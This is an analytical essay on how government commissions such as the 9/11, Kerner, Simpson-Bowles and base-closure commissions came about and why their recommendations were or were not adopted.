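Relatives of people killed in the attacks began travelling to Washington in autumn 2001 to demand an independent investigation. One of their groups, the Family Steering Committee, recorded the campaign in its *Commission Timeline*. In December 2001 Lieberman and Senator John McCain introduced a bill to create a commission. In July 2002 the House voted 219 to 188 for a commission confined to intelligence failures. In September, after the Joint Inquiry's hearings had revealed new mistakes, the Senate voted 90 to 8 for a broader one.

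The White House had opposed a commission but now said it supported one. In October negotiators announced a deal that collapsed within a day. The administration wanted to appoint the chairman, and it objected to the number of votes needed for a subpoena and to the length and scope of the investigation. Legislators accused the administration of secretly trying to kill the commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Accuse Bush of 9/11 Deceit*. Victims' relatives held a candlelight vigil outside the White House. Bush signed the law on November 27, 2002, and won the right to name the chairman.

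President George W. Bush chose Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as chairman, but Kissinger resigned after 16 days because victims' families wanted him to name his consulting firm's clients. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, replaced him, with Lee Hamilton as vice-chairman. Ernest May, who became the commission's senior adviser, recounts these events in History News Network's *When Government Writes History*. Kean believed the commission was "set up to fail". Each party's leaders had picked five members, the subject was highly contentious, and the report was due in an election year.

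### Fights over documents and witnesses

The members had subpoena power but preferred to negotiate. They did subpoena the Federal Aviation Administration and the military's air defence command, which had been slow to hand over records.

The hardest fight was over the President's Daily Brief, the secret intelligence summary that the CIA sends to the White House each morning. The White House first refused all access. In November 2003 it agreed to let four of the ten members see some of the briefs, under restrictions. Democracy Now! (2003) reported that Max Cleland, a Democratic member, said the investigation was "now compromised". According to the liberal Center for American Progress, the commission asked for 360 briefs and was allowed 24. The families were angry with the commission as well as with Bush. In February 2004 their Family Steering Committee complained in *Failure to Subpoena the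 White House* (2004) that the members had negotiated for more than ten months without success.

The compromise worked out better than the families feared. Zelikow and one Democratic member, Jamie Gorelick, read all the briefs, and Kean and Hamilton eventually reviewed them too. May thought the White House was much more helpful than press reports suggested. A subpoena would have asserted the commission's rights more strongly, but a court case over it could easily have outlasted the commission.

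Public testimony also put pressure on the White House. In March 2004 Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, testified that the Bush administration had neglected al-Qaeda before the attacks. The White House had refused to let Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, testify in public, but it gave way within days of Clarke's appearance. Earlier that year the commission had won two more months to finish its work, despite resistance from Bush and the Speaker of the House, Dennis Hastert. The extension moved publication from May to July, just before the party conventions.

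### How ten members agreed on every word

The trust that led Slade Gorton and others to forgo minority opinions came partly from work Kean and Hamilton had done from the beginning. *Bipartisan Investigations* (Kojm and Klein 2017), co-written by Zelikow's deputy, Christopher Kojm, describes their methods. Members held private dinners. The two leaders hired a single staff by mutual agreement, without separate Republican and Democratic aides. They always appeared on television together and asked the other members to appear in bipartisan pairs. The commission was also exempt from the open-meeting rules, so members could settle their disagreements in private.

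The form of the report also helped. Zelikow and May planned it as a narrative history, and Hamilton saw that this would let members debate the facts before the recommendations. The plot developed mostly under President Clinton and succeeded under President Bush, so the writers could balance anything embarrassing to one administration with something embarrassing to the other. They also removed interpretive language, even adjectives and adverbs. They didn't say which president was more to blame. Some critics thought this failed to hold officials accountable, but Kojm and Klein defend that decision as essential to unanimity.

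Even so, Kojm and Klein recall that a partisan split in the commission looked possible around the time of Clarke's testimony. When Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed Gorelick, a former Clinton official, for failures of counterterrorism policy, her Republican colleagues defended her. By the end, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How the D's and R's faded in 9/11 commissioners' task*, the commission had never split along party lines in a vote.

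Kojm and Klein report that by then 70 percent of Americans said they were following the commission's work closely. *Commission Accomplished*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, recounts that Kean thought the Government Printing Office's price for the report was too high, so he and Zelikow gave it to a commercial publisher that would sell it for $10. The report became a bestseller.

### From report to law

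| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 27, 2002 | Bush signs the law creating the commission |
| July 22, 2004 | The commission publishes its report |
| August 2 | Bush endorses a national intelligence director |
| August 27 | Bush signs four executive orders as a first step |
| October 6 | The Senate passes its bill, 96 to 2 |
| October 8 | The House passes a very different bill, 282 to 134 |
| November 20 | The House adjourns without voting on a compromise |
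| December 5 | Negotiators agree on wording to protect the defence secretary's authority |
| December 7 | The House passes the final bill, 336 to 75 |
| December 8 | The Senate passes it, 89 to 2 |
| December 17 | Bush signs the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act |

Laurie West Van Hook, a staff historian at the office the law created, used notes of White House meetings to show how suddenly the report changed the debate. Bush's senior national security officials met on July 20, two days before the report was published, and didn't discuss intelligence reform. When they met again on July 26, they agreed that reform was necessary and that the administration had to lead it. These notes are stronger evidence of the report's influence than Tama's interviews because they were written at the time.

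The election explains much of the hurry. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, endorsed every recommendation on the day of publication, and a member of Bush's national security staff reasoned that any president would ignore the subject "at his peril". Kean had seen the election as a threat to the commission, but it helped greatly, because the members had agreed among themselves and neither candidate wanted to look less serious about terrorism than the other.

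Also that day, Senate leaders gave the bill to Lieberman's committee, which the Republican Susan Collins now chaired, because they expected the intelligence and armed services committees to fight over the reforms. In *Present at the Beginning* (Collins and Harman, 2024), Collins writes that she and Lieberman agreed the next day to settle their differences in private and present a united front. Former commission staff helped the committees with the bill. In the House, the main champions were Jane Harman and Peter Hoekstra, the senior Democrat and Republican on the intelligence committee.

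Two powerful House Republicans almost stopped the commission's main proposals. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, feared that a strong director would interfere with intelligence for troops in Iraq. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, wanted immigration measures in the bill. Their objections led the House to adjourn on November 20, although the president and a majority in Congress supported the bill.

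After the commission officially closed in August, its members kept campaigning through a privately funded non-profit, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, with Kojm as president. Kean urged Bush to intervene in the negotiations, and members joined the families and senators in appealing to the White House after the bill stalled. Relatives watched the final House debate from the gallery. The campaign had an awkward moment in October, when House Republicans produced a memorandum in which Zelikow seemed to accept many of their terms, and commission members had to distance themselves from it.

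Hunter finally accepted a sentence promising that the new director wouldn't "abrogate" the authority of cabinet secretaries. Participants still disagree about who deserves credit. Collins remembers Vice President Cheney as a strong advocate of the bill, while Harman, writing in the same article, remembers him continuing to oppose it.

### What Congress weakened or left out

The commission wanted the new intelligence director to work in the White House and receive the national intelligence budget directly. Congress hid most intelligence money inside the Pentagon's budget, so this change would have required the government to publish the total. Bush refused to publish it. Democrats opposed putting the director in the White House, which they believed had distorted intelligence about Iraq. The final law created a separate office for the director and left three large agencies, including the National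 Security Agency, under the defence secretary. It also limited the director's power to move money and people between agencies.

In 2008 Senator John Warner told Mike McConnell, the second director of national intelligence, that he didn't seem to have the authority over agencies that Congress thought it had given him. "No, sir, I do not," McConnell replied. John Lehman, a Republican member of the commission, later wrote that the members had intended a powerful director with fewer than 300 staff, who would cut layers of bureaucracy rather than add one.

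The law also set up a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to check that new security measures didn't erode Americans' rights. In 2012, Glenn Hastedt called it "virtually invisible" under both Bush and Obama. Congress had made the board independent in 2007, but it then went more than four years without enough members to function.

Congress was willing to take power from agencies but not from its own committee chairs, so it did least about the proposals to reorganize its committees. As Brookings explained at the time, the commission wanted one committee in each chamber, or a single joint committee, to oversee intelligence and control its funding. It also wanted one main committee for homeland security, as the Hart-Rudman commission had. The White House left these changes out of its bill because it expected Congress to find them too provocative, and neither chamber's bill included them.

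The commission's members judged the government's progress harshly. In December 2005 they graded it on their 41 recommendations and gave one A minus, nine Cs, twelve Ds and five Fs, with most of the rest Bs. In 2011 Kean and Hamilton still listed nine recommendations as unfinished. But Kojm and Klein say that the government adopted most of the 41. Both assessments can be right, because a recommendation can count as adopted once it is written into a statute, while the report card graded what agencies and Congress had done.

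### Were the reforms a mistake?

Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, thinks the commission succeeded for bad reasons. In The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design*, he argues that frightened Americans wanted a visible fix and that the members, with help from a public relations firm, released their plan when the candidates were least able to question it. He makes three main criticisms of the plan itself:

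- The idea of a director was decades old, so it can't have come from what the investigators learned about the plot.
- Officers share information through informal contacts, and the worst lapses before the attacks came from carelessness or overwork under existing rules, which a new organisation chart wouldn't cure.
- The director sits above agencies that mostly answer to other cabinet secretaries, which adds a layer of bureaucracy without putting anyone in charge.

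Zelikow accepts that a national intelligence director was a "preexisting solution", but replies that the problem was old too. The Joint Inquiry had shown that intelligence managers couldn't shift enough money and people to al-Qaeda even after they had made it a priority. He also denies that he steered the members towards a director. He suggested strengthening the existing post in his own draft, and the members pressed for a new one.

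That answers Pillar's point about the idea's age, since an old proposal can still suit an old problem. His criticism of the haste is stronger. Van Hook quotes a former senior intelligence official who compared the White House meetings to watching people who had never been to medical school take out his appendix. Pillar's complaint about the extra layer is also strong, and Zelikow gave the Senate a similar warning in 2004, testifying that a separate office without real authority would be a bureaucratic "fifth wheel". Zelikow and Lehman blame the dilution, while Pillar thinks that no director could command these agencies, because cabinet secretaries will always insist on controlling their own intelligence staff. In 2010 he nevertheless advised leaving the new system alone, because another reorganisation would be disruptive. In *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us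 any safer*, Pillar (2021) still criticised the system, arguing that it had increased the distance between agencies.

Amy Zegart, who counted the failed reforms of the decade before the attacks, also thinks the commission's reforms have achieved little, according to Dahl. Tama, who judges commissions by adoption rather than results, replies that even the weakened director has helped the agencies share information and cooperate. Harman and Collins both helped write the law. Harman's verdict is an "unqualified yes", although she regrets the size of the director's office, and Collins believes the reforms might have exposed the plot had they existed in the late 1990s. Nobody has shown how many attacks, if any, the new structure has prevented, so the evidence that the commission made Americans safer is much weaker than the evidence that it changed the government.

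### How it overcame two usual disadvantages

The 9/11 Commission earned the highest impact rating in Tama's study despite its congressional origin and broad mandate. He concludes that a panel's origins "do not dictate its impact" and that much depends on how its members do their jobs.

The commission reported almost three years after the attacks, a delay that would normally have ended its chances of changing policy. But the victims' families kept public attention on the attacks. Al-Qaeda's allies bombed trains in Madrid less than two weeks before the televised hearings of March 2004, and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons gave legislators another reason to want reform. The presidential election then created a new opportunity to change policy just as the report came out. Being created by Congress may even have helped the commission in one respect, because few Democrats would have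 trusted a panel chosen by Bush to investigate him.

The broad mandate made a balanced history possible by letting the members examine the policies of two presidents, which the Joint Inquiry's narrower investigation couldn't do. The breadth also did less harm than usual after the report came out. Dahl suggests that many Americans saw the recommendations as a few simple ideas, such as the new director of national intelligence. Congress spent the autumn arguing mainly about the director's powers, while the commission's other proposals drew much less opposition.

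Other commissions can copy the single staff, the focus on facts and the campaign after publication, but they can't recreate the circumstances. Kojm and Klein say the scale of the attacks produced a "universal demand for answers" and gave the members an unusually strong reason to agree. The bill also had a unanimous report behind it, a president's support and 96 votes in the Senate, yet two committee chairmen nearly defeated it.

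## Why do governments ignore commission reports?

Most commissions have far less support than the 9/11 Commission had, and governments ignore their reports for several reasons, often at once. The sponsor may have wanted only to postpone a decision or deflect blame. The commission's findings may embarrass the sponsor, or its members may disagree. A government may ignore even a good, unanimous report if it is under no pressure to act, if acting would make millions of voters worse off, or if it has just replaced the government that asked for the report.

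### Do politicians appoint commissions to avoid blame?

In Tama's retelling, Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel to two presidents, used to joke that a president should blame his predecessor for his first serious crisis, appoint a commission in the second and prepare to hand over to a successor in the third.

The best statistical evidence for this suspicion comes from Britain, where ministers usually decide whether to hold an inquiry into a disaster or scandal, even when they might share the blame. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) used national newspapers from 1984 to 2003 to find issues that could have led to an inquiry. He found 620 that didn't lead to one, and governments appointed inquiries in only about 6.6 percent of all cases.

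He then compared the inquiries with a random sample of the other issues, using a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The factors included how close the blame came to the government, how much newspapers covered the issue, how popular the government was, whether an election was near, and whether ministers had already refused an inquiry. He concluded that short-term blame avoidance, press coverage and the government's popularity strongly influenced whether governments appointed an inquiry. His data cover investigations of past events and leave out panels that advise on policy, so his findings apply more to crisis commissions than to agenda commissions.

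Research on Chile suggests that commissions have limits as a way to avoid blame. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026) links greater use of expert commissions between 1990 and 2022 to unpopular presidents and frequent critical events. Governments used commissions less when events were severe or prolonged, perhaps because giving experts authority over a grave crisis is riskier than keeping it.

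British critics say that appointing an inquiry protects a minister by kicking an issue "into the long grass", where the public forgets about it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, tested this by counting newspaper articles about 40 events over eight weeks. Ministers had appointed inquiries into 18 of them. Coverage fell steeply with or without an inquiry, and he found no significant difference in how fast it fell. He suspects that observers mistake an ordinary decline for an effect of the inquiry. Governments tend to appoint inquiries into the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage in the first few weeks anyway.

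Forty events are too few to rule out a small effect, and eight weeks is a short period over which to judge an inquiry that may last years. An inquiry can also help a minister without reducing coverage, because it gives the minister something to say when reporters ask what the government is doing.

Kitts (2005) makes a similar case about American presidents in *Presidential Commissions and National Security*. He studied five panels, on Pearl Harbor, the CIA's domestic activities, the MX missile, the Iran-contra affair and the September 11 attacks. He describes such panels as damage control that helps presidents deflect criticism and keep control of policy. The Pearl Harbor panel consisted of a Supreme Court justice and four military men, one of them a friend of the secretary of war. The Iran-contra panel examined a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and pass the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels.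 It portrayed President Reagan as confused and out of touch, while a congressional committee and an independent counsel concluded that he had actively presided over the policy.

In *Commission the Truth*, a review of the book, Max Holland broadly accepts Kitts's conclusion but complains that Kitts takes congressional investigations at face value, though they are politically motivated too. Not all of Kitts's examples fit his argument, since Reagan wanted the MX panel to win votes for a missile rather than to contain a scandal, and George W. Bush had resisted the 9/11 Commission. Five famous cases can show that presidents use commissions for damage control, but not how often they do.

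### Robb-Silberman: a defensive commission that led to reforms

Bush's motives for creating the Robb-Silberman Commission in February 2004 fit Kitts's account well. The Washington Post reported at the time that he wanted to get ahead of the controversy over Iraq's missing weapons, which threatened his re-election. The commission reported in March 2005, after the election. A New York Times editorial said the members could have saved a lot of time and paper by not publishing.

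Three months later Bush had endorsed 70 of the 74 recommendations, according to the White House's *Bush Administration Implements WMD Commission Recommendations* (2005). He promised to study three more and rejected one, which was classified. Besides the new FBI service, he ordered the Justice Department to combine its national security work, and in March 2006 Congress created the post of assistant attorney general to run it. Tama also credits the commission with the "mission managers" who coordinate all intelligence work on a subject such as North Korea or Iran. An intelligence official told him that John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, had modelled his entire strategic plan on the report.

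The scandal over Iraq's missing weapons kept up the pressure for reform. It also helped that the president could carry out nearly all the commission's recommendations by order, without a vote in Congress, as The Washington Times (2005) reported. More than 50 of the recommendations concerned Negroponte's new post, and they reached him just as he was starting work and needed a plan.

The commission's mandate probably helped too. It left out the White House's own handling of the intelligence, which made the commission a poor check on the president. But because the members blamed the agencies and said little about the White House, Bush could adopt their proposals without admitting that he had done anything wrong.

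### Kerner: findings the president didn't want

President Lyndon Johnson announced the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders on July 27, 1967, after deadly riots in Newark and Detroit. Otto Kerner, the Democratic governor of Illinois, chaired it, with John Lindsay, the Republican mayor of New York, as his deputy. The historian Steven Gillon writes in Time that Johnson hoped the crisis would have passed by the time the commission reported. Johnson also expected its 11 mainstream members to endorse his existing social programmes. The commission included four members of Congress, two from each party, as well as a union leader, a business executive, a police chief and the head of a moderate civil rights organisation.

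The members of the Kerner Commission visited the riot areas and were shocked by the poor schools, poor sanitation and lack of jobs. Their unanimous report, released on March 1, 1968, blamed the riots on "white racism" and warned that the country was becoming "two societies", one black and one white, "separate and unequal". They recommended six million new housing units, more federal spending on education and higher welfare payments.

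Johnson refused to accept a copy of the report and didn't sign the customary thank-you letters to the commission's members. Tama thinks the report embarrassed him by implying that his Great Society programmes weren't working. It also arrived when he was paying for the Vietnam War and facing opposition within his own party, so he couldn't have carried out its proposals even if he had liked them.

Many voters didn't like them either. The report sold more than two million copies, but a Gallup poll soon after its release found that only 36 percent of Americans agreed that the country was moving toward two separate societies. Gillon writes in The Daily Beast's *The Dire Diagnosis on U.S. Race Relations That Never Gets Old* that large majorities of white Americans opposed federal efforts to integrate schools or housing. Senator Fred Harris, a commission member, recalled that his father, a small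 farmer in Oklahoma, took news coverage of the report to mean that he should pay more taxes to help people who were rioting in Detroit.

The report probably helped to pass the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which banned discrimination in selling and renting homes, so Tama goes too far in saying that it produced no significant changes in policy. Southern senators had blocked similar bills in 1966 and 1967 by filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster then took two-thirds of the senators voting. The third attempt of 1968 failed on March 1, the day the report came out. Supporters of the bill, including two members of the commission, then cited the report in the debate, and on March 4 the Senate voted to end the filibuster with exactly the votes needed.

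The report could easily have decided a vote that close, although Senator Edward Kennedy (1999) recalls in *Fair Housing* that support had been growing throughout February and that the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, had already agreed to a compromise. There is more direct evidence from the House, where John Anderson, a conservative Republican who had opposed fair housing, switched sides on April 9 in a committee that then voted 8 to 7 to keep the Senate's bill alive. Martin Luther King's assassination five days earlier had shaken him, but he also said that reading the whole report had helped change his mind.

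The commission also influenced people outside Congress. The head of the police chiefs' association said the commission's advice had helped police and the National Guard handle the riots after King's death. Newspapers and broadcasters tried to hire more black journalists. Neither the police nor the press needed Johnson's support or a large federal budget to follow the commission's advice.

McLaughlin (2021), in *The story of America*, calls the Kerner report a policy failure but argues that policy is the wrong measure, since Johnson had also asked the commission to explain what had happened and why. Americans were still quoting its explanation 50 years later, which is an achievement even though the report didn't get the housing built.

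### Simpson-Bowles: a split vote on an expensive plan

In 2010, President Obama created a fiscal commission led by Alan Simpson, a former Republican senator, and Erskine Bowles, President Clinton's former chief of staff. Their plan to reduce the federal deficit included spending cuts, higher tax revenue and changes to Social Security and Medicare. The commission needed 14 of its 18 votes to endorse the plan formally, but only 11 members supported it on December 3 (The Washington Times, 2010). According to TheBlaze (2010), the Democratic leaders of the House and Senate had promised to bring the plan to a vote only if it got 14 votes in the commission.

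The journalist Jon Harsch listed how each member voted. Grouping the votes by the members' jobs shows where the support was.

| Members | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senators | 5 | 1 |
| Representatives | 1 | 5 |
| Private citizens | 5 | 1 |

Each party's serving legislators split evenly over the plan, with three Democrats and three Republicans voting for it and three of each voting against. John Spratt, the only representative in favour, had just lost his seat. Every House member returning to Congress voted no, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Plan Draws Diverse Support* (2010).

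The Christian Science Monitor's *Deficit commission's work is finished. What happens next?* points to elections as a likely explanation. House members face one every two years and senators every six. Of the three Republican senators who voted for the deficit commission's plan, one was retiring and the other two didn't have to run in 2012.

The votes partly support Tama's advice to appoint former politicians rather than serving ones, since the private citizens voted 5 to 1 for the plan and the legislators split evenly. But the senators backed it at the same rate as the private citizens. There were too few votes to be sure, but how soon members faced an election seems to have mattered more than whether they held office.

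Those who voted no objected to different parts of the plan, so any concession to one side risked losing votes on the other. House Republicans opposed its $1 trillion in tax increases and its failure to undo Obama's health care law, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal Commission Fails to Advance Debt-Reduction Plan* (2010). Most of the House Democrats thought the cuts would hurt the middle class. Andrew Stern, a former union president whom Obama had chosen, also voted no.

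Three more votes probably wouldn't have turned the 2010 debt plan into law. Republicans were about to take control of the House, so the Democratic Speaker had only a few weeks left to keep her promise of a vote. The plan's opponents included Max Baucus, who chaired the Senate's tax-writing committee, and Dave Camp, who was about to chair the equivalent House committee. In 1983 the Greenspan Commission had an ally, Robert Dole, in Baucus's position, and Congress couldn't ignore the pension shortfall. Nothing forced Congress to deal with the debt in 2010.

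### The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission: a split between the parties

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain the 2008 crash. Democratic leaders chose six of its ten members and Republican leaders chose four, so the Democratic appointees could issue a report without Republican votes. Neither party's appointees could do this on the 9/11 Commission.

Blahous, in *How to Run a Successful Commission (or Not)*, published in December 2010, says that a party-line vote delayed the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report past its legal deadline. Another party-line vote limited the minority members to nine pages each in the 512-page commercial edition. At least one member leaked unflattering versions of colleagues' views to the press. When the report appeared in January 2011, all six Democratic appointees endorsed it and all four Republicans dissented.

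By then Congress had already passed its main response to the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act, which Obama signed in July 2010. Even a unanimous report would have come six months too late to influence it.

### Did better leadership make the difference?

Blahous wrote his article to compare this panel with Obama's fiscal commission. He had been the executive director of George W. Bush's 2001 commission on Social Security, whose proposals never became law. He thinks a successful commission needs four things:

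1. Both parties already agree that someone must solve the problem.
2. Both parties agree that ordinary politics won't solve it fast enough.
3. Legislators on both sides find the members credible.
4. The commission has skilful leaders, with support from the White House and Congress.

Blahous considers leadership the most important factor. He writes that Simpson and Bowles listened to their members and kept their confidences. They adopted the left's concern for poorer pensioners and dislike of tax breaks, and the right's wish to contain costs and lower tax rates. He thinks the leaders of the financial crisis panel used their majority to support one party's account of the crash. He expected people to dismiss that panel's report as partisan, and thought Simpson and Bowles's fiscal plan would influence budgets "for months if not years to come".

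He correctly predicted that the crisis panel would divide by party, but he was only partly right about the fiscal commission. According to Tama, Obama's deficit proposals of April 2011 drew heavily on the commission's ideas. That August Congress capped annual spending on many programmes, which resembled one part of the commission's plan, but it never enacted the plan's tax and Social Security reforms. In March 2012 the House voted 382 to 38 against a budget modelled on the plan.

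Blahous defines a successful commission as one whose recommendations later laws reflect "to a significant extent". By that test the fiscal commission mostly failed. But he also says that if elected officials didn't take up its ideas, that would be their choice rather than the commission's failure. If officials' refusals don't count against a commission, almost any well-run panel is a success.

The comparison still helps explain how commissions reach agreement. Good leadership probably helped Simpson and Bowles win 11 votes for a plan full of unpopular measures. But leadership couldn't create the first two conditions on Blahous's own list, which were weak from the start. He recalls that Republicans suspected the fiscal commission was a way to get an "independent" recommendation for higher taxes, and reportedly considered not appointing anyone to it.

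The two panels also had different jobs. Members of a fiscal commission can trade a tax increase for a spending cut, but members who disagree about whether bankers or government housing policy caused a crash have less to trade, because a compromise might be an explanation that nobody believes. The financial crisis panel might have tried the 9/11 Commission's method of setting out the facts without dividing up the blame, but its Democratic majority didn't have to. Blahous, who had worked on a Republican president's commission, blames only that majority for the breakdown.

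### When the government changes

A new government has less reason to defend advice that its predecessor requested, as the members of the Hart-Rudman Commission found when they reported to the new Bush administration.

Britain's argument over care for elderly and disabled people shows how a change of government and the fear of offending voters can together keep a commission's proposal from taking effect. In 2011 a commission under the economist Andrew Dilnot proposed a limit on how much anyone would have to pay for their own care. In 2014 Parliament passed a law allowing for a limit, but Conservative governments kept postponing it, and Labour cancelled it soon after taking office in 2024. In January 2025 Labour announced another independent commission. The New Statesman (2025) commented that a cynic might say politicians had known the answer for years but didn't know how to carry it out without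 losing votes. Ministers presumably hoped that a new inquiry would provide consensus and political cover.

Governments sometimes have good reason to appoint another commission on how to fund care, since costs change and a new government may want advice it trusts. But another commission can't reduce the cost of care, and unless the parties agree on who should pay, ministers will probably face much the same choice after it reports.

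### What could the members have done differently?

| Commission | Within the members' control | Outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| Kerner | Its language, and the number and cost of its proposals | Johnson's hostility, the cost of the war, white voters' opposition |
| Simpson-Bowles | The mix of tax increases and spending cuts | The 14-vote threshold, the choice of members, the lack of a crisis |
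| Financial Crisis Inquiry | Its treatment of the minority, the missed deadline | The 6–4 party balance, the earlier passage of Dodd-Frank |

Milder language in the Kerner Commission's report wouldn't have won over President Johnson. Gillon writes that Johnson turned against the commission within weeks of announcing it, and later broke a promise to ask Congress for its funding, hoping to force it to close before it could report. A shorter list of proposals might have helped more. Jelani Cobb suggests that the members may have recommended too much. The one major law they helped to pass, on fair housing, cost the government very little, while building the six million homes they proposed would have required huge sums.

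Simpson and Bowles had less room to improve their result, because Obama had set the voting threshold and chosen to include so many legislators. They could have written a smaller plan that more members would accept, but it would have done less about the debt. The financial crisis panel's members could have produced a more credible history by working together, but they couldn't have influenced a law that Congress had already passed.

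Members can do a lot to make a report credible, but sponsors usually control whether it has much chance of adoption. They choose the members, the mandate and the date, and they can wait until after an election or a vote in Congress. Sponsors can therefore let a commission fail quietly without interfering with its work.

### Do commissions let politicians escape responsibility?

Critics object that politicians who give hard decisions to an unelected panel are avoiding the job voters elected them to do. Barack Obama made a similar complaint during the 2008 presidential campaign, when he called John McCain's proposal for a commission on the financial crisis "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". Less than two years later, Obama created a commission on the national debt.

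Tama accepts that politicians often use commissions to avoid difficult subjects, but he calls commissions "an instrument, rather than a betrayal, of democracy". He thinks Congress often can't pass moderate reforms that many Americans would support. When he wrote in 2011, about 40 percent of Americans called themselves independents, more than identified with either party. He argues that most independents tend to support commissions' proposals, so commissions can make the government more responsive to the public.

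His reply works better for the 9/11 Commission, which had broad public support, than for the Kerner Commission, whose members were trying to change the public's mind. Congress arguably reflected majority opinion when it declined to fund the programmes the Kerner Commission proposed. People who call themselves independents also don't necessarily prefer a compromise between the two parties.

Commissions can only advise, so elected officials still have to vote on their proposals or openly decline to, and voters can judge them for that choice. The objection would be stronger if a law forced the legislature to accept or reject a commission's plan without amending it.

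It is also stronger when both parties use a commission for political cover. Reagan and the Democratic Speaker agreed not to attack the Greenspan Commission's proposals, so voters who disliked the result had no major party to turn to. Tama explains why a government might need that cover to act, but those voters still lost a choice between the parties on the issue.

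## Can the law make governments answer a commission?

Governments usually have no legal duty to answer a commission. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress seldom has to act on a commission's report or even reply to it. The president must answer committees that advise him under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but the Act requires only a written answer.

A few laws and procedures go further. The strongest puts a panel's plan into effect unless elected politicians block it. Other commissions have given legislators fully drafted bills and then published counts of how many became law. Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries rely mainly on formal government replies and public consultation.

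### Base closures: adoption by default

For most of American history, presidents opened and closed military bases much as they liked. That ended in 1977, when Congress reacted to two decades of large closures by requiring long studies before bases could be closed. Opponents could challenge those studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, the law effectively stopped the Pentagon from closing any sizeable base in the United States.

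Most legislators could agree that the country had too many bases, but each had a reason to protect the one at home. Suppose that closing a base saves taxpayers $100 million a year and costs the local House district $40 million. (The numbers are invented.) Spread over 435 districts, the saving is worth about $230,000 to each, so the local member will fight hard and hardly anyone else will care. If Congress votes on 50 such bases one at a time, the 50 members can protect one another. If it votes on all 50 together, each district's share of the saving is about $11.5 million, and 385 districts receive it without losing a base.

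In 1988 Congress let a bipartisan commission, appointed by the secretary of defence, draw up a single list for legislators to accept or reject whole. The commission proposed closing or realigning 145 facilities, where "realigning" means moving units or work elsewhere. The procedure worked, but the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* notes complaints of partisanship in the choice of bases. A 1990 law therefore gave the president the power to nominate commissioners, subject to Senate approval. Under the version Congress used in 2005, a round went like this:

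1. The Pentagon proposed a list, using published criteria that ranked military value above savings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked its data.
2. The commission visited bases, held open hearings and changed the list where it disagreed, typically over about four months.
3. The president accepted the whole list or sent it back for another look. If he never forwarded a list to Congress, the round ended.
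4. Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution. If it didn't, the closures went ahead.
5. The Pentagon had two years to start and six to finish.

The fourth step shifts the burden from supporters to opponents. An ordinary commission's proposals need a majority in the House, usually 60 senators and the president's signature to become law. Here, the list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution to block it. A president who had just approved the list would presumably veto that resolution, so in practice opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers.

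They never came close. The table shows the number of major bases closed in each round and the vote on rejecting the list.

| Round | Major closures | Votes to reject the list | Votes against rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 43 (House) | 381 |
| 1991 | 26 | 60 (House) | 364 |
| 1993 | 28 | 12 (Senate) | 83 |
| 1995 | 27 | 75 (House) | 343 |
| 2005 | 24 | 85 (House) | 324 |

Opponents could not use the courts to get around the procedure either. Senator Arlen Specter sued to save the Philadelphia naval shipyard, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1994.

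The first four base closure commissions made 499 recommendations (Congressional Research Service, 2001). Later commissions changed 48 of them, which left 451 for the Pentagon to carry out. No purely advisory panel has a comparable record. The Pentagon put the cost of those rounds at about $23 billion and expected them to save $5.7 billion a year from 2002, but GAO doubted the estimates (Government Executive, *GAO questions base closure savings*, 1998).

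### What default adoption couldn't do

The 2005 round was by far the most complicated. The Pentagon sent the commission 222 recommendations involving 837 separate actions (GAO's *Military Bases* (2005)). The commissioners rejected some, including the proposal to close the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, and told the president that the Pentagon had "vastly overestimated" its savings.

One-time spending still rose from an expected $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mostly because of construction that the original plan had left out. Lucian Niemeyer, a Pentagon official, later said that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee these costs, and that the department had deliberately used the round to renew its buildings. Because members vote on the whole list, they cannot remove a bad project from it, just as they cannot rescue their own bases.

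Congress can also decline to use the procedure again. President Clinton accepted the 1995 list of base closures but promised to keep jobs at two closing air force depots, in California and Texas, by bringing in private contractors. Republicans accused him of protecting votes in two large states, and Congress didn't authorise another round until the end of 2001. After the 2005 round, the Pentagon asked for a new one every year from 2013 to 2017. It estimated that 19 percent of its capacity was surplus. Congress responded by banning new rounds in the annual defence laws.

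### Why it suited military bases

By the late 1980s the Cold War was winding down, and there was broad agreement that the armed forces should have fewer bases. The remaining question was which bases to close, and the Pentagon could rank them against criteria that Congress had seen in advance. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, most players preferred almost any reasonable list to deadlock, and the default stopped a minority from removing individual bases from the list.

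Attempts to copy the procedure suggest how much that agreement mattered. In President Obama's 2010 health care law, Congress created a board whose plans to contain Medicare spending would take effect unless legislators passed an alternative. The parties disagreed bitterly about whether Medicare needed such cuts. No president nominated a member, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. That same year Congress set up a procedure for veterans' hospitals and clinics, modeled on the one for military bases. In 2022 a bipartisan group of senators refused to consider the nominees for its commission, which therefore never met.

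In both cases politicians defeated the default by leaving the panel empty. A legislature can usually undo a procedure it has imposed on itself, and it will if enough members dislike the outcome the procedure is leading to.

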